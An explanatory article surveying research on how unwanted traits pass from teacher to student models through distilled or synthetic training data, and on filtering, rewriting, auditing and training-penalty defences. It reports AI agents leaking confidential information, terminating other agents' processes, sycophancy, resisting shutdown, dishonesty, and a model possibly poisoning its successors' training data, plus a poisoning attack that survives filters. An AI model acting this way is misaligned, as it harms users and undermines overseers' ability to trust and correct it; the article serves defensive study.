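Researchers used on-policy distillation to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Pythia with an OLMo model. The training text never mentioned bears, but the student could still learn from the probability the teacher gave the word. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one. Some apparently hidden transfer between models may therefore depend on information visible in the probabilities.

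Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A failed transfer from model A to model B is therefore poor evidence that B can't influence A.

The theorem about shared starting weights doesn't cover these cases. If Qwen's answers can influence Granite, the signal must mean something similar to both models, and it may be partly visible, for example as a more careful way of weighing evidence. Tang and Yen ran two safety classifiers over the answers, but do not report testing whether putting the answers into a model's prompt would change its choices without training. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear whether imprinting is really hidden or just too subtle for the people and filters that check the data.

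### How these experiments differ from a Magpie-style pipeline

Tang and Yen supplied the questions and altered the teachers, neither of which happens in a Magpie-style pipeline. Their results for the unaltered teachers are therefore the most relevant to a developer who uses an off-the-shelf model.

When the original Qwen3-32B was the teacher, all three students moved towards its harm avoidance rate of 50.6%. Granite moved the most, from 24.1% to 44.7%. When the teacher was the original Mistral-Small, which avoided harm in 36.8% of scenarios, Granite moved towards the teacher's rate, but Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral became less cautious and moved away from it. An ordinary teacher can therefore change this disposition by about 20 percentage points without anyone intending it, though not always towards its own level. Tang and Yen report no control students fine-tuned on their own answers, so some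 of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

Magpie datasets are also much larger, with 300,000 conversations in the standard sets against 6,943 questions here. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that with more data, the trait a student picked up from its teacher became stronger and more specific. With 1,000 examples unrelated to animals, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose more than its preference for any other for only 2 of 16 animals, and a teacher that preferred tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite rose most for 14 of the 16. Students of a malicious teacher gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Adding new examples had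 more effect than repeating old ones, so a small pilot could make a large dataset look safer than it is. They also found transfer between model families, but it was noisier and they needed matched controls to detect it.

The data also differ in subject. Tang and Yen kept only science answers they could check, while Magpie data include advice and planning, where a teacher's attitude to risk can appear openly. A reviewer might notice some of this, but the student would also train on direct examples of the disposition.

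The teacher's choice of questions could strengthen or weaken the effect. Askin and colleagues found that changing the training data while keeping the same teacher changed how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher still determined which kinds of request it affected most. A teacher that accepts harm and writes its own queries might, for example, ask more often about deadlines and costs, which would give its student more practice in putting them first.

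## What filtering, rewriting and auditing the data can remove

Choosing the teacher is a developer's first chance to keep an unwanted trait out of the student. Each later safeguard works on data that may already contain the trait.

### Choosing and testing the teacher

Alex Cloud, the first author of *Subliminal Learning*, suggested in VentureBeat that developers use teachers and students with different base models. However, the imprinting experiments passed a disposition from Qwen3 to Granite, and Liu and colleagues describe transfer between models as substantially weaker rather than absent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that researchers do not observe subliminal learning between models from different origins.

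Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found one setting in which transfer was no weaker when the teacher and student had different base models. Students learned to match a teacher's probabilities on random text, with the teacher's favourite word left out of the loss. A student built on RedPajama-3B, which other developers had pretrained separately, gave the word an average probability of 58%, compared with 53% for a student that shared the teacher's base model. Madl's main experiments used logit distillation between models with the same tokenizer, so they are weaker evidence about a finished text dataset. Switching to an unrelated teacher can also make the student lose some of its other skills, as in the refusal experiments.

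Mixing teachers dilutes each one's traits. In the imprinting study, replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers was enough for one student but not for another. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method by Narang and colleagues for cases where several datasets cover the same task and only a minority carry a trait. The method uses a consensus to keep the trait out of the answers, but doesn't prevent any model from learning the trait. Neither approach helps if most of the teachers share the trait, which is plausible when they learned from the same older models.

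*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) suggests testing the teacher directly. This takes few resources compared with generating a large dataset, but an ordinary test covers only the traits someone thought to include. For example, the harm-accepting teacher in the imprinting study looked normal on tests of knowledge and of responses to harmful requests.

Developers can check a teacher's activations for a trait using persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers and others introduced in 2025. Lambert explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Software calculates the vector **v** by comparing activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that don't, much as SafeSteer calculates its refusal direction. A developer can then monitor how strongly the model's activations point along **v**. The vectors appear to persist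 through training, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early pretraining checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. But the standard procedure does not work for every trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), it missed a vector that researchers then recovered by borrowing one from a related fine-tuned model. Failing to find a vector is therefore weak evidence that a teacher lacks the trait.

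### Filtering harmful actions

Content filters work best when a person or program can recognise the examples that contain unwanted material. Magpie's filters drop poor answers, and OpenAI's filter removed references to its models' favourite creatures. Dixit (2026) tested whether such filtering is enough for records of AI agents at work in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent completing tasks with software tools. The instructions required the agent to run into an obstacle and overcome it, for example by terminating another agent's process. Gemini then made a second dataset by deleting the harmful steps and any references to their results from the first. For a third dataset, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each of the three datasets and on a sample of similar size from ToolACE,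 a public dataset on tool use. The table shows how often each model leaked confidential information in 1,000 runs of a scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests.

| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6 |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5 |
| ToolACE | 7.3 |

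Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. But more than half of the increase also appeared after training on records that were harmless from the start, so only the remaining nine points or so can be due to the harmful instructions behind the first dataset.

Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread throughout each record, but some of it may still have been visible. Gemini filtered the records under instructions to leave the system message unchanged, and that message listed the agent's tools, including those for monitoring resources. A language model checked the tool names and found nothing suspicious. Deleting steps also changed the mix of tools in the records. The experiment shows that deleting harmful actions can be insufficient, but not that a more thorough filter would fail. The leaking rates come from a single test prompt, so the effect might differ in other situations.

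The model that wrote the data also mattered. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmless records for the same tasks, the student leaked information in 11.0% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the other generator. The confidence intervals for these rates are barely separate. Neither generator is from the Llama student's model family, so the theorem about shared starting weights doesn't explain the results.

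In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack based on subliminal learning. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, and it worked whichever model wrote the data or was trained on them. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing the model after training. Some of the signal may be detectable in the text, since Gisler and colleagues note that associations with the trait remained after filtering in the group's earlier experiments.

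A list of forbidden words can miss related tokens that carry a preference for those words. Madl took a public list of 403 offensive terms and excluded the single-token terms from the training loss. Five of the excluded words still became 1,000 to 100,000 times more likely in students whose teachers favoured them. The list contained few of the related tokens.

### Rewriting the text

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass on a trait through its phrasing alone, using faithful paraphrases that leave the content unchanged. GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only the paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that mentioned the animal or related words. A second model rejected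 about 2% of the surviving paraphrases that it checked.

The table compares each student with one that trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite animal.

| Teacher's favourite | Difference in student's preference (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | Yes |
| Eagle | +11.1 | Yes |
| Owl | +3.6 | No |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Yes |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Yes |

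The effect was large for only two of the five animals, but for those two it persisted even when the sentences insulted the animal. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures" had a preference for dolphins 18.1 points higher than the control's. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so reading about dolphins doesn't alone explain the increase. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports a similar result for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, with a stricter filter for related content.

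These experiments show that checking a text's meaning is not enough. They don't test whether an unbiased model could clean a biased teacher's text, because the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases. The imprinting study did test this, and the students' dispositions still differed after other models had rewritten the answers. Draganov and colleagues also had another model paraphrase every example in one of their 11 failed defences.

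Paraphrasing the questions alone seems no more reliable. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried this on mathematics data from teacher models that had favourite animals, and many of the students still acquired their teacher's preference. Rewriting a whole dataset also requires a second round of generation, and the rewriting model can introduce its own traits.

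### What an audit can detect

Madl argues that no single audit works for every trait, because what an audit can detect depends on which part of the network carries the trait to the student. Madl tests a candidate part by removing or altering it and checking whether the transfer stops while ordinary learning continues.

In the small network that recognises handwritten digits, the hidden layers carry the signal. Here an auditor can predict the transfer before training the student, using a measure that Madl calls coverage:

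$$\text{coverage} = \cos(d_0,\, \Delta\theta_T)$$

The vector *d*₀ is the direction of the student's first training step, and Δθ_T is the total change in the teacher's weights during its own training. Madl trained students on 54 kinds of random noise, and coverage correlated at 0.95 with how well the students later recognised digits.

A language model's preference for a single word passes to a student differently. Madl excluded the favourite word from the loss, but its probability in a Pythia student still rose from below 0.01% to about 50%, because the signal came through entangled tokens, whose vectors in the last layer resemble the favourite word's. When Madl also excluded the 100 most similar tokens, the probability fell to 3%, while excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency changed nothing. Coverage predicted these preferences well in one Pythia model but no better than guessing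 in a Qwen model. Even in Pythia the match was misleading, because the transfer did not depend on the shared starting weights that coverage measures.

Word preferences are easy to find after training. Madl compared each student with 30 placebo students, trained the same way but without the trait, and looked for words that had become unusually likely. This separated affected from unaffected students almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5. Altering the favourite word's vector then removed the preference without measurable damage to the model.

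The same audit failed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A student of a sycophantic Gemma teacher acquired 63% of the teacher's effect even though the loss excluded words such as "yes" and "wrong". Excluding the tokens most similar to those words lowered the figure only to 59%. The scan showed that the student was unusual in some way, but altering the flagged words' vectors did not make it less sycophantic.

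| Trait | Prediction before training | Detection after training | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in a small network | Reliable | Not needed | Depends on the network |
| Preference for a single word | No reliable method | Reliable | Alter the word's vector |
| Sycophancy | Weak | Shows a change but not its nature | None found |

The sycophancy result is the most worrying for developers because sycophancy, like accepting harm to reach a goal, depends on the situation and doesn't correspond to one word. But Madl's students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and their prompts contained the kind of factual claims that trigger sycophancy, so the result isn't evidence that sycophancy passes through sampled answers on unrelated subjects. Madl also tested word preferences with sampled text. When students trained on number sequences written by the teacher, the probability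 of a favourite digit rose only to 1.7%.

### Scoring a dataset before training

A persona vector can also give a whole dataset a score. One simple version compares the average activations on the dataset *D* with those on a neutral dataset *D*₀:

$$s(D) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{D} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{D_0}\big)$$

A high score suggests that the text expresses the trait, so scoring could help with Magpie data that contain advice or plans, but it is less promising for hidden signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 number sequences from a steered teacher with those on 512 neutral ones, and found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal. The gradients, which indicate how training on the data would change the model, did align with the teacher's steering vector, but the researchers already had that vector and doubt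 they could have identified the trait without it. The log-likelihood score of Aden-Ali and colleagues has a similar limitation, because the auditor must first write a system message that describes the suspected trait.

Some methods search for a trait without the auditor having to specify it. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, is meant to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words. An auditor can also show samples to a person or a language model and ask what training on them would do. Ye and colleagues tested this with 64 datasets, each known to cause at least one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In a typical trial, a machine learning researcher spent about two and a half minutes on a dataset and then chose one behaviour from the list.

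In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers whose answers counted chose a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviours. The best language model reached 86%, but when it did not choose the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Language models are therefore useful for checking a dataset, but there is limited reassurance when one finds no problem. Larger models were not always better at the task.

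Egan and colleagues instead look for the trait in the weights. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each and records the change in weights, Δ_j. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every Δ_j to a similar degree, while skills should vary with the task. With Δ̄ for the average change and *S* for the matrix of variances and covariances across the datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

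$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 3, 9 and 3 in the direction of a skill. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. Because the two sets of movements are uncorrelated, the formula divides each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences in Qwen2.5 7B, using ten tasks, including continuing lists of musical instruments and summarising news. To correct the model trained on one task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Subtracting the right amount of that direction removed the preference with little effect on the task. Much larger changes along the same direction made the model mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, which gives an auditor a way to identify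 the trait.

The formula always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The method also misses traits that appear in only some kinds of data, and it requires a training run for every dataset. A Magpie developer could produce suitable datasets by steering one teacher towards different subjects with system messages, but Egan and colleagues tested only prompts they supplied.

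### Limiting what the student learns

Yanagisawa and colleagues found a penalty during training more reliable than paraphrasing. Their method, liminal training, adds a term to the usual loss that discourages the student θ from moving away from its starting point θ₀:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_{\theta}\big)$$

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. In experiments with mathematics solutions, ordinary training raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, compared with 0.9 points with the penalty. The students' scores on school mathematics improved almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0), although Llama 3 8B's improvement was 7.3 points smaller.

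This method doesn't require the developer to know the trait. But all five students were already chat models, so they could learn the task while staying close to their starting point. A base model has to change a lot to become an assistant, and the same penalty might prevent some of that change. The corridor method of Liu and colleagues is more selective because it restricts movement only along a monitored direction, but the developer must know which direction to monitor.

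### Testing the student against a control

An auditor can test the finished student without finding the signal in the data, but a report of a hidden goal means little unless the same auditor finds none in a control model. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers and tried to identify a hidden quirk without a list of possibilities. When it read 50 answers to direct questions, it reported no quirk in only 18% of attempts for a student with a benign teacher and 8% for an untrained Llama 70B model. It usually claimed that the model wanted to maximise user engagement. With two other sets of questions, it reported no quirk in the untrained model in about half of the attempts.

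The control should have the same starting model, prompts and training settings as the student, and differ only in the teacher. Comparing the student with the untrained model is not enough. In Dixit's results, standard safety scores fell by similar amounts after training on any of the datasets, including ToolACE, so they could not be used to identify which data caused the additional leaking. A matched control requires another dataset and training run, and several more if the developer repeats the comparison with different random seeds. If the control's teacher has the same unwanted trait, the comparison will also fail to detect it.

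An audit's results also depend on when the model is tested and at what numerical precision. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a trait could rise sharply during training and then fade, so testing only the final model can miss a trait present in an earlier checkpoint. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can alter a preference the model learned subliminally. A developer who releases a quantised student should therefore test that version.

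### Keeping records of which model wrote what

Provenance records help a developer find which datasets and models to check when a problem appears, though they don't remove a trait. Gisler and colleagues recommend tracking which model wrote each dataset, and Madl considers control over the training process the best available protection against traits like sycophancy. Useful records would also include the teacher's instructions, which would have given a developer a reason to treat Dixit's filtered data differently from data written as harmless.

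Records are only as reliable as the information suppliers provide, and they do not replace tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that even full access to training data is usually not enough for a rigorous audit, because the same data can produce different models depending on how the developer trains them.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic writes that it uses existing Claude models to generate training data for future models and to help assess those models' alignment. The same tendency could therefore influence both the data and the assessment of the result. Anthropic also reports using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for data generation. In its risk report on that model, and in a report on an earlier one, Anthropic assesses the possibility that a model poisons its successors' training data. That would be deliberate sabotage, which differs from passive inheritance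 because it requires intent.

According to Ye and colleagues, an ordinary-looking dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. The connection was found only after the model's release, and Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8.
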